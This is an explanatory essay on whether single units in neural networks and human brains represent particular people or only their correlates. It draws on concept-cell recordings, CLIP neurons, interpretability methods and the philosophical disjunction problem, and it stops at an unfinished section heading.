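# When an internal unit represents a particular entity rather than its correlates

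## What it means for a unit in a network to stand for something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those calculations, and nobody decides in advance what each calculation will do. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works therefore have to examine its internal calculations. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Neuroscientists do something similar when they record from single cells in a living brain.

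Researchers in both fields often report that some internal part "represents" a particular person, place or concept. Here, a *unit* is any such part, and an *entity* is the particular thing it supposedly stands for. The evidence is usually that the unit becomes active when the entity appears in the input. But the unit also tends to become active for the entity's *correlates*, which are other things that often turn up with it, such as its name, a look-alike, an associate or a typical setting.

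### One claim and its rivals

The claim "this neuron represents Barack Obama" is a realistic one. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports a neuron in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that the paper's search picked out again from most misspelled and rephrased versions of Obama's name. Suppose that a similar neuron, in a brain or in a network that accepts pictures as well as text, fires whenever Obama comes up. That firing also fits several other accounts of what the neuron stands for, each of which differs from "Barack Obama" on some input, though perhaps on none that the researchers tried.

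| What the neuron might stand for | An input that separates this from Obama himself |
|---|---|
| The string of letters "Obama" | An article about Obama, a city in Japan |
| A face of a certain shape | A photograph of an impersonator |
| His wife, Michelle Obama | An account of her childhood |
| The office of president | A text on the presidential veto |
| US presidents in general | A biography of Abraham Lincoln |

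Such rivals occur in practice. The search by Yona and colleagues assigned the same neuron to Troy and Helen of Troy, and another to Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The shared word is the most likely explanation, although Helen and Troy also appear together in the stories.

These differences have practical consequences. If the neuron tracks the string "Obama", anyone who uses it to predict the model's behaviour will get the article about the Japanese city wrong. A monitor (a program that watches internal activity and raises an alarm) would flag that article and miss a text that calls the man only "the 44th president". An engineer who tries to make the model forget Obama by switching off a neuron for US presidents in general may also damage its recall of Lincoln. In each case, the neuron could have passed every earlier test, because the man and his correlates occur together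 in familiar inputs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main safety uses of research on network internals, including monitoring and editing. It also notes that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one relying on something robust and the other on a brittle shortcut. A claim about what a unit represents ought to help tell two such models apart, but it can do so only if it distinguishes the entity from the correlates a shortcut would rely on.

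### Reading and changing what happens inside

A *neuron* in an artificial network is a small calculation that combines many incoming numbers into one, called its *activation*. The neuron "fires" on an input when its activation for that input is high. (Biological neurons fire by sending electrical pulses, which neuroscientists count.) The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

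A *direction* in that space is a fixed set of weights on the neurons, for instance a large weight on one, a small weight on another and a negative weight on a third. To measure how strongly a list of activations *h* points along a direction *v*, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Researchers study directions because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, called superposition, is that networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions by overlapping them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about large language models, not an established fact.

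To untangle the overlap, researchers often train a second, auxiliary network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions that it has learned:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here the *d*s are the dictionary items, and each *z* is the amount of its item to include. In the standard version, training penalises both reconstruction errors and large *z*s, so that nearly all the *z*s are zero for any one input. Each dictionary item is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. People or other AI models label the features after training by looking at the inputs that activate each one most, so a label such as "Barack Obama" is at first a guess based on correlation.

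A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations, such as whether a text concerns Obama. If the probe does well on new texts, that is evidence that the activations *carry information* about the property, meaning that observing them changes the probability that the property is present. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more, because the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the property, and later layers may never use what it detected. A probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing either, since a more powerful probe might have recovered it.

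Other methods change the activations and observe the effect on the output. *Ablation* means switching off or suppressing a unit to see what the network can no longer do. *Steering* means raising a unit's activation or adding some multiple of a direction to the activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scaled a single neuron's activation up and down while the model answered questions about the capitals of US states. In most examples, at least one setting changed the model's top answer from the capital (such as Austin) to the state (Texas). So the neuron influences the answer, and single neurons can still be worth studying despite the overlap. But an intervention may alter several things at once, so Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of causal influence and not as a full explanation.

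### The vehicle and what it is about

The printed word "Paris" is made of ink and has five letters, neither of which is true of the city. Philosophers call the ink the *vehicle* and the thing it stands for the *content*. In a network, the vehicle is a computational state, such as a neuron's activity or the strength of activation along a direction. The content is what that state is about, and it determines whether the state is correct or mistaken on a given occasion.

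Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers often blur a representation's vehicle, the part of the model that does the representing, with its content, what it represents. The word "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two lets researchers ask what a model has learned to represent without also asking which parts represent it. The phrase "the Obama neuron" answers both questions at once, whereas the neuron's layer and number identify the vehicle exactly without specifying its content.

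Even a careful definition of a feature can leave open whether a unit represents a particular entity or something correlated with it. Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a structure in the activations that is predictive of, and causally relevant to, the concept's presence or expression. This requires more than correlation, but a neuron for US presidents in general could meet the definition for "Barack Obama" and equally for "Abraham Lincoln". In Obama's case, the neuron's activity would help to predict that he is under discussion, and suppressing it could change what the model writes about him.

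### Thin and thick senses of "representation"

The word "representation" is also used in two senses. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* opens with two toy examples. In one, researchers have tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-3 is given a sentence in which a doctor told a patient that "she was unwell", and is asked who was unwell. It answers that the patient was, but names the doctor when "she" is changed to "he". The suggested explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

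Harding asks what it would take for either explanation to be true. She doesn't need either to be true, and she expects the real ones to be much more complicated. Machine learning researchers commonly call any internal activation a representation. In this thin sense, BERT has a representation of the sentence about John however badly it handles the sentence, and the representation cannot be wrong, because "representation" only means whatever numbers the model computed. The explanation about "waltzes" needs a thicker sense, because it claims that some state inside BERT wrongly represented the word as a verb and that this mistake led to the wrong verdict. A representation in the thick sense can be correct or mistaken, and it helps to explain why the system succeeds or fails at its task. Harding proposes three criteria for it: the state carries information about a property, the system uses this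 information, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. She leaves open whether language models have any such states.

The thin sense is useful in engineering, where people want to compare and compress encodings without first settling what they are about. The mistake is to use evidence for a thin claim to support a thick conclusion. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) find this mistake in the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a 2024 proposal that large models converge on similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence compares which inputs each model encodes as similar to one another. Landau and Keren object that two models can agree on these similarities without anyone knowing what either model's states are about. The Obama claim can lead to the same mistake, because a list of inputs that activate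 a neuron supports the thin claim, while the word "represents" suggests the thick one.

### How usage varies between fields

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that the rest of the system could use, and the system may actually use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Signals in the retina, for example, carry useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is in a usable format.

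From these aspects the authors build three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is fairly common in machine learning. By this standard, an "Obama neuron" represents the man, his name, his wife and the presidency if its activity depends on each of them, and it never misrepresents anything.

Level 2 adds assumptions about what would be useful or usable, which make it possible for a representation to be wrong. A typical Level 2 study trains a simple probe to recover information that matters for some task. In the paper's hypothetical example, electrical outlets, which can look like little faces, drive a face-responsive area of the brain exactly as real faces do. Judged by information alone, the area represents "a face or a face-like object", so its response to the outlet is correct. Philosophers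 call the problem of ruling out such either-or contents the disjunction problem. If the area's task is to identify other people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the researcher supplies the task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about it.

Level 3 requires that the state affect what the system does. Philosophers often apply this requirement, and interpretability researchers increasingly use methods that can test it. Neuroscientists can meet it too. For example, part of the evidence that one area of a monkey's brain represents the direction of motion is that interfering with the area changes the monkey's judgements of direction. But knowing what a state causes does not settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain triggers its snapping at prey, yet people still argue over whether the activity there means "food" or "small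 moving thing".

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally polled visitors to their poster, asking at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. The answers varied widely. Some people placed their thinking a level above their published work, and nobody placed it below. The poll was tiny, but its results fit the literature, where a paper may show that a unit carries information and leave the reader to assume that the network uses it.

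### Three questions inside one claim

Someone who doubts that a neuron represents Barack Obama could be asking any of three things.

Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats, and not about dogs or cat-shaped things. The candidates they mention include the unit's relations to inputs, the system's outputs, the training examples and other representations. An answer would be an account of what makes a neuron represent Obama, whether or not anyone could check that it does.

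Probes, ablation and steering provide evidence about what a unit represents. A neuron's response to fifty photographs of Obama may be good evidence about its content without being what gives it that content, just as a birth certificate is good evidence of who someone's parents are but does not make them the parents. The questions of how to find out what a unit represents and what fixes its content still depend on each other. An experimenter with no view about what fixes content cannot say whether a response to an impersonator counts against the claim that the neuron represents Obama or is an error.

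**Which part of the network is the unit?** *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder, and components of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. These do not always coincide. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, yield coarser or finer features depending on choices the experimenter makes. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. This matters for the Obama claim because the neuron may be only part of what represents him. If the network encodes Obama as a pattern across fifty neurons, even a careful test of one of them may give a confusing result.

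## Units that respond to one person, in brains and in networks

The best-known evidence that a single unit can stand for a particular person comes from patients with severe epilepsy. Some of them spend a week or more with electrodes in their brains so that surgeons can find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and some patients agree to look at photographs of celebrities, relatives and famous buildings while researchers record. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

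### Selectivity, sensitivity and invariance

Units fire to varying degrees, so researchers set a threshold and count anything above it as a response. Here *R* means "the unit responds" and *E* means "the input shows the entity" (for example, Barack Obama).

- *Sensitivity* is P(*R* | *E*), the probability of a response when the input shows Obama.
- *Selectivity* depends on P(*R* | not *E*), the probability of a response when the input shows something else. The lower this is compared with the sensitivity, the more selective the unit.
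- *Invariance* depends on P(*R* | *E*, *f*), where *f* is the form in which Obama appears, such as a photograph, a drawing or his printed name. A unit is invariant if this probability stays high across forms.

A unit that responded to every input would have perfect sensitivity and invariance for Obama, so neither is much evidence that a unit represents him unless the unit is also selective. Measured selectivity depends on which inputs the test includes as "not *E*". A unit that responds to all US presidents will look perfectly selective for Obama if the test includes no other president.

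Nor does high selectivity guarantee that a response is a reliable sign of Obama. That depends on the reverse probability, which Bayes' theorem gives as

P(*E* | *R*) = P(*R* | *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*R* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*R* | not *E*) P(not *E*)]

Suppose a unit always responds to Obama and also responds to 1% of other people. If 10% of the pictures in an experiment show Obama, 92% of the unit's responses will be to him. If he accounts for 0.1% of faces outside the laboratory, the figure falls to 9%, although the unit has not changed.

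Invariance rules out some simple visual explanations, because a photograph of Obama and his printed name have no obvious shape or colour in common. But the name is also a correlate of Obama, so a unit that responds to both might represent the man or anything the patient associates with him.

### Recordings from the human brain

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from 993 units in eight patients. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures, six times each, to find out which ones provoked a response. Later the same day, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had provoked a response. In these later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

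The researchers then measured how well each unit's firing separated pictures of one person from all other pictures, using the area under a ROC curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the person provokes more firing than a randomly chosen picture of something else. It is 0.5 for a unit that cannot separate them and 1 for a unit that separates them perfectly. Fifty-one units scored higher for one person or thing than for any of 99 random groups of pictures, and 38 of these responded to individual people. The median score was 0.94.

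One unit in the hippocampus, tested with 87 pictures, responded to all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and scored 1.00. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the printed words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of Berry masked as Catwoman, whom she played in a film, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. The Catwoman comparison is especially useful because the person differs while the costume stays the same.

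A "unit" in these recordings is either a single neuron or a *multi-unit*, which is several neurons picked up by the same wire whose signals are too alike to separate. Of the 993 units, 650 were multi-units. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, so their double responses may have come from two neighbouring neurons that each responded to one of the two.

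Six presentations per picture are too few to compare responses in detail, so Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) used 30 in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*. For each person, they showed three pictures and the written name, and played the spoken name. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded to a total of 47 identities, with a few units responding to more than one. These units were mostly either on or off. When two pictures of the same person both provoked a response, the strength of the responses differed significantly in only 20% of pairs.

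Units responded to the written name for 38% of the 47 identities and to the spoken name for 45%. Only 28% of the identities produced responses to both the written and spoken name as well as invariance across pictures.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in recordings from 1,415 units in 17 patients, who learned a short picture story in the evening and slept while the recording continued. Of the 339 units that responded to a picture, the researchers set aside 25 that responded to more than one. Only 86 of the remaining 314 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed. The researchers call these *concept cells* and the others merely selective.

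| Study | Units recorded | Units that responded | Responses to the written name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | 993 | 132 | 8 of 132 units (6%) |
| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 450 | 35 | 38% of 47 identities |
| Niediek and colleagues, 2026 | 1,415 | 339 | 86 of 314 selective units (27%) |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different thresholds and the 2020 study counted identities instead of units. The percentage also varied by brain region. In the sleep study, 43% of the selective units in the amygdala responded to the name, compared with 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. Even so, a unit's response to photographs of one person is poor evidence that it will respond to that person's name.

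### How many people a unit responds to

Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, and a unit responds to one of 100 whom the researchers show. If the 100 are a fair sample, the natural estimate is that the unit would respond to about 100 of the 10,000. An "Obama neuron" would then also respond to about 99 other people who were not in the experiment.

The estimate is rough, but its uncertainty can be worked out. Let *a* be the fraction of all the people known to the patient that would make the unit respond. (Neuroscientists call this its *sparseness*.) If the researchers show *S* people and the unit responds to *s* of them, and if every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives *a* a probability density of

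(*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* people from *S*. For one response among 100, the density peaks at 1%. The middle 95% of it runs from about 0.24% to 5.4%, or from 24 to 540 of the 10,000 people.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) applied this reasoning to 1,425 units from 34 recording sessions. They extended the formula to cover all the units in a session together, including the many that never responded, because counting only those that did would be misleading. Their best estimate of *a* was 0.54%, with a 95% probability that it was below 1.4%. At 0.54%, if an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. A typical picture would activate around five million of the roughly one billion neurons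 in the region.

The number of responsive units also suggests that units respond to more than one thing. If every unit responded to exactly one of 10,000 things, fewer than 1% of units should respond in a session with 88 pictures. In the 2005 study, 13% did. Researchers do choose pictures that the patient knows well, and familiar people may have more neurons devoted to them, but these effects would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference.

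The estimate assumes that all units are equally sparse, but there is some reason to doubt this. At 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the researchers found about eight. Perhaps some units respond to many things and others to hardly any. Waydo and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound, partly because the electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. They also consider the possibility that these neurons signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

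Testing only a sample of pictures also limits what researchers can conclude when a unit doesn't respond. Niediek and colleagues point out that any of their unresponsive units might have proved selective if the set had included the right picture.

### Associates, learning and recall

When a unit responds to a second person, that person is often connected with the first. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, conclude that the cell probably represented the series. The Nautilus article *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* describes it as representing Rachel, Aniston's character.

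The response doesn't establish either reading. Kudrow plays a different character in the series, so a cell for Rachel would respond to her only by association. But a cell for Aniston herself could also respond to Kudrow by association, because the patient connects the two. To separate these readings, researchers would have needed other pictures, such as the empty *Friends* set or a co-star who looks nothing like Aniston.

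Rey and colleagues combined their results with earlier ones to estimate how much the groups of neurons that respond to different stimuli overlap. When a patient sees two different pictures of Bill Clinton, about 80% of the neurons that respond to one also respond to the other. The overlap is about 40% between his picture and his written name, about 4% between Bill and Hillary Clinton, and under 1% between Bill Clinton and someone unrelated, such as the footballer Lionel Messi.

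So the whole group of active neurons can easily distinguish the Clintons, even though some neurons in it cannot. If a neuron responds to two associated people, an observer with access to that neuron alone would often be unable to tell which of them the patient was looking at. The strength of its firing helps little. In an earlier experiment of this kind, pairs of such responses differed significantly in strength only 14% of the time, no more often than responses to two pictures of one person. The timing of the responses differed somewhat more often between people.

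Neurons can form new associations within minutes. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, looked in patients' brains for units that responded to a person but not to a landmark, or the other way round. They made a composite picture of the person in front of the landmark, had the patient learn the pairing, and then showed the two separately again. One hippocampal neuron fired 13.1 times per second for a member of the patient's family and 3.6 times for the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen the two together once, its rate for the tower alone rose to 7.6. Of 51 responsive units, 21 began to respond to the newly paired picture without a significant change in their response to the other pictures.

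The neuron may have come to stand for both the relative and the tower, or for the episode that joined them. Or it may have stood for the relative throughout, with the tower now bringing that person to mind. The sleep study gives some support to this last possibility. When patients recalled the story, the concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture came up, with nothing on the screen to prompt them. If recall alone can activate a concept cell, the cell may respond to an associate that isn't part of what it stands for.

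### When the patient sees one person or the other

A unit in the 2005 study responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the printed words "Sydney Opera" and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, and the researchers scored the two buildings as one landmark. Scoring them separately would have made the unit look less selective. By combining them, the researchers assumed that the unit's response depends on which building the patient believes is pictured.

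Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2014), in *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tested an assumption of this kind. For each patient they chose two familiar people, only one of whom made a recorded unit respond. They blended the two faces by computer and picked three blends that the patient found ambiguous. Just before each blend appeared, the patient looked at one of the original faces. This tends to make the blend look like the other person, so the patient identified the same image as one person on some trials and as the other on the rest.

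The units' firing followed which person the patient reported seeing. One hippocampal unit responded to the actress Whoopi Goldberg but not to the singer Bob Marley. When the patient reported seeing Goldberg in a blend of the two faces, the unit fired 7.8 times per second, similar to its response to her photograph. When he reported Marley, it fired 2.4 times per second. A simple classifier could predict which person he would name from the firing on a single trial with 77% accuracy. Across all the units, the patient's decision had a significant effect on the firing, but the face shown beforehand did not.

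The classifier beat chance for only 23 of the 75 responses that had enough trials to test. In about a fifth of cases, it could also distinguish an unblended picture from a blend that the patient had recognised as the same person, so the firing did not depend on the patient's decision alone.

A unit can be mistaken only if its activity can differ from what is really there. The Goldberg unit's firing changed with a judgement that could be false, while the image stayed the same. If the unit merely tracked certain shapes in the image, it would be right whenever those shapes were present. A blend is not really a picture of either person, so no report about it is plainly wrong. The temple is a clearer case because the patient was mistaken about the building and the unit fired in line with the mistake. An impersonator who fooled the patient would be another clear case.

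These units can still be described as never mistaken. The Goldberg unit may represent the patient's belief that someone is Goldberg, in which case it was accurate each time he reported her. The recordings fit this reading as well as they fit "Goldberg", because when the unit fires in error about who is there, it still correctly signals what the patient believes.

### Person units in artificial vision

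Researchers can examine every unit in an artificial network, which no recording from a brain allows. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a 16-layer network already trained to recognise faces. Every layer contained units whose average activation differed between celebrities. In the earliest layers, features as simple as contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up could be enough to separate one celebrity's photographs from another's, so a statistical test for "identity-selective" units can pick out a unit that detects make-up.

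Some units responded especially strongly to one celebrity, and others to several. In two late layers, about 25% and 37% of the units that responded to several celebrities did so for people whose faces were close together in the network's representation. The researchers report the same pattern in human neurons, based on earlier work on patients. This complicates the explanation that a cell responds to two people because they are associated. A cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow might do so because they were both in *Friends* or because they look similar, since both are fair-haired actresses.

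A classifier that used only the identity-selective units could also tell apart 50 new people, who were not among the celebrities used to find those units. So a unit that seems to represent one celebrity may instead detect some feature that helps distinguish faces in general.

A further reason for caution is that the network could still recognise faces reasonably well without its person units, because other units carried enough of the same information. Switching off all the units that responded to a single celebrity hurt recognition about as much as switching off a random 10% of all units. Switching off all the units that responded to several celebrities hurt it less, and switching off both groups hurt it about as much as switching off a random 30%.

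OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a unit connects a face with a name, which they cannot do with a network that processes only faces. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image-processing half that responded to particular public figures and fictional characters, and they themselves compared these neurons with the human recordings. The example in OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Multimodal neurons*, is a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing, to a photograph of a spider and to an image of the printed word "spider".

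The label "Spider-Man" covers only some of this. A neuron that responds to the hero, the animal and the word might stand for any of them, or for a cluster of things that go together in captions. In this respect it differs from the Halle Berry cell, which did not respond to other women's names or to Catwoman images without her. (The "Obama neuron" that Yona and colleagues found in a language model raises a similar question, but with text alone.)

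CLIP also has a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to his first vice-president, Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, often for related things, rather than with a dedicated neuron for each person. On this account, the Trump neuron is part of how CLIP represents Pence. They also noticed that what a neuron responds to can change distinctly between medium and strong activation, so a researcher's conclusion about what it represents may depend on the threshold they choose.

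CLIP used text in an image to decide what the image showed, so the researchers could make it misclassify an object by adding a written word. They called this a typographic attack. For the same reason, a monitor that relied on a neuron responding to both a man's face and his name could raise an alarm at his name badge.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

Neuroscientists debated whether individual cells represent particular people long before they could record such cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the term "grandmother cell" to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969. In the joke, a surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost every association with his own mother, and the surgeon moves on to grandmothers. In Poland, Jerzy Konorski had already seriously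 proposed a similar idea, which he called "gnostic units". Barwich considers the idea a failure, though a useful one, because nobody ever settled what it meant. Some authors meant a cell for one's own grandmother, and others meant a cell for grandmothers in general.

Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, uses recordings from single cells to defend the idea of grandmother cells. He counts a cell as a grandmother cell if it encodes a complex concept invariantly across pictures, text and sound. The Halle Berry cell qualifies, and so does a cell that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, though it also fired less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg. Roy also cites an experiment in which patients saw two overlaid pictures, each tied to one of their own neurons, and tried to bring out one picture by thinking about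 it. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. But Roy also counts cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, and by that standard a cell for US presidents would be a grandmother cell too. His evidence is much stronger for abstract coding in single cells than for cells that each represent one person.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues had rejected the stricter idea in 2005. Some of their units responded to more than one person, and they had tested only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. They had also found effective pictures quickly, which suggested to them that each cell responds to more than the one thing they happened to find. They concluded that the code is sparse, with few neurons active for any one person, but that no neuron responds to only one person.

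In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) argue that selective neurons are no evidence for grandmother cells. In a distributed code, each person corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. If the patterns are sparse enough, a neuron that takes part in 100 of them will usually respond to only one picture, or none, in a session with 100 pictures. They also object that the brain has too few neurons to give every experience its own. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies that nobody ever proposed such neurons for unfamiliar faces or novel thoughts, since the theory concerns only familiar things.

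Collins and Jin (2006) calculate in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a code with grandmother cells can be efficient if other cells also encode the input in a distributed way.

More recordings of the same kind would narrow the estimate of how many people a cell responds to, but they might not end the dispute. The critics assume that a cell represents everyone who activates it, and a defender can deny this. On Bowers's definition, which Roy quotes, a grandmother cell represents a single familiar thing and does not directly help to represent any other. The Aniston cell's response to Kudrow shows that it is not a grandmother cell only if the response helps the brain to represent Kudrow. If the rest of the brain treats the cell's firing as a sign of Aniston regardless of what caused it, the response to Kudrow is a side effect of association, or a mistake.

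## Misrepresentation and the disjunction problem

Anyone who calls the Aniston cell's response to Lisa Kudrow a mistake assumes that the cell stands for Aniston rather than for "Aniston or Kudrow". The disjunction problem, named for statements of the form "A or B", is the problem of justifying that assumption. Kudrow is a messy example because the patient does connect the two women. A cleaner example is a unit that fires for an actress and also for a woman who impersonates her on stage. Most people would say that this unit represents the actress and that its response to the impersonator is an error, but the following argument seems to show that they are wrong.

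1. The unit fires for the actress and for her impersonator.
2. A unit represents whatever its firing carries the most information about.
3. The firing carries more information about "the actress or her impersonator" than about the actress alone.
4. So the unit represents "the actress or her impersonator".
5. When the impersonator makes the unit fire, one of those two women is present, so the unit is right.
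6. The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the unit fire, so the unit is never wrong.
7. But representations can be wrong.

The unit fires for both women. A state that can never be wrong represents things only in the thin sense. Most philosophers therefore reject or amend the claim that a unit represents whatever it carries the most information about, but it is hard to find a replacement.

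In a standard philosophical example with the same structure, someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. If horses and cows at night both activate this person's "horse" state, the argument implies that the state means "horse or cow at night" and that the person has made no mistake.

### Natural and non-natural meaning

The distinction between meaning that allows for error and meaning that does not goes back to *Meaning* (Grice, 1957). If a patient's spots mean measles, one cannot sensibly add that he hasn't got measles. Grice calls this *natural* meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice calls this *non-natural* meaning, and a unit must have something like it for its response to the impersonator to count as an error.

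Grice also argues that the causes and effects of a sign do not explain its non-natural meaning. Hearing that Jones is an athlete tends to make people believe that Jones is tall, but tallness is only a correlate, not part of what "athlete" means. On Grice's explanation, roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. This explanation does not apply to a neuron, because its firing is not the utterance of a speaker.

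Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, asks for an explanation of the form "*R* represents *S* if and only if *C*", where *C* is stated without words such as "means" or "intends". This rules out saying that a network's unit represents the actress because researchers have labelled it that way.

Causal theories looked promising partly because they work well for particular individuals. Fodor notes that one tiger can look exactly like another, but only one of them left this set of prints. A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister because she was the one in front of the camera. But a photograph has a single sitter, whereas a unit fires many times and different people can make it fire. A causal theory has to say which of these causes determine the content. Correlation alone cannot do this because, as Fodor points out, correlations may be strong or weak but there is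 no such thing as a miscorrelation.

### A worked example

Suppose that researchers show a network 1,000 images and record whether the unit fires.

| What the image shows | Images | Images on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| The actress | 50 | 45 |
| The impersonator | 10 | 8 |
| Someone or something else | 940 | 5 |

*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

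H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

As before, *R* means that the unit responds and *E* that the image shows a given entity. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about *R* minus the average uncertainty that remains after learning whether *E* is true:

I(*R*; *E*) = H(P(*R*)) − [P(*E*) H(P(*R* | *E*)) + P(not *E*) H(P(*R* | not *E*))]

The unit fires on 58 of the 1,000 images, so the uncertainty about its firing is H(0.058), or 0.319 bits. Learning whether an image shows the actress leaves

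0.05 × H(45/50) + 0.95 × H(13/950) = 0.123 bits

so the mutual information with "actress" is about 0.20 bits. Learning whether the image shows either woman leaves

0.06 × H(53/60) + 0.94 × H(5/940) = 0.076 bits

so the mutual information with "actress or impersonator" is about 0.24 bits. This is the pattern that Fodor describes, in which a state correlates better with a disjunction than with either half of it. Once someone knows that an image shows one of the two women, learning which one reduces the uncertainty about the unit's firing by only another 0.0005 bits.

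Even if the unit fired on only three of the ten pictures of the impersonator, the disjunction would still score slightly higher (0.211 bits against 0.209). A unit that doesn't fire on most pictures of the impersonator can therefore still represent "actress or impersonator" by this measure.

The content can be widened further. If it is "actress or impersonator", the unit is still wrong on the five other images that made it fire and on the seven pictures of the two women that did not. The content with the highest mutual information is "one of these 58 images", which accounts for all 0.319 bits. This content is useless as a description because it can't be used to predict the unit's response to a new image, but with it the unit makes no errors.

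A stricter definition of information leads to the same conclusion. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state, is 1. When the unit fires, the probability that the image shows the actress is 45/58, or 78%, and the probability that it shows either the actress or an impersonator is 91%. By Dretske's standard, the firing carries neither piece of information, and a state that met the standard could not occur when its content was false.

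### Attempts to exclude the impersonator

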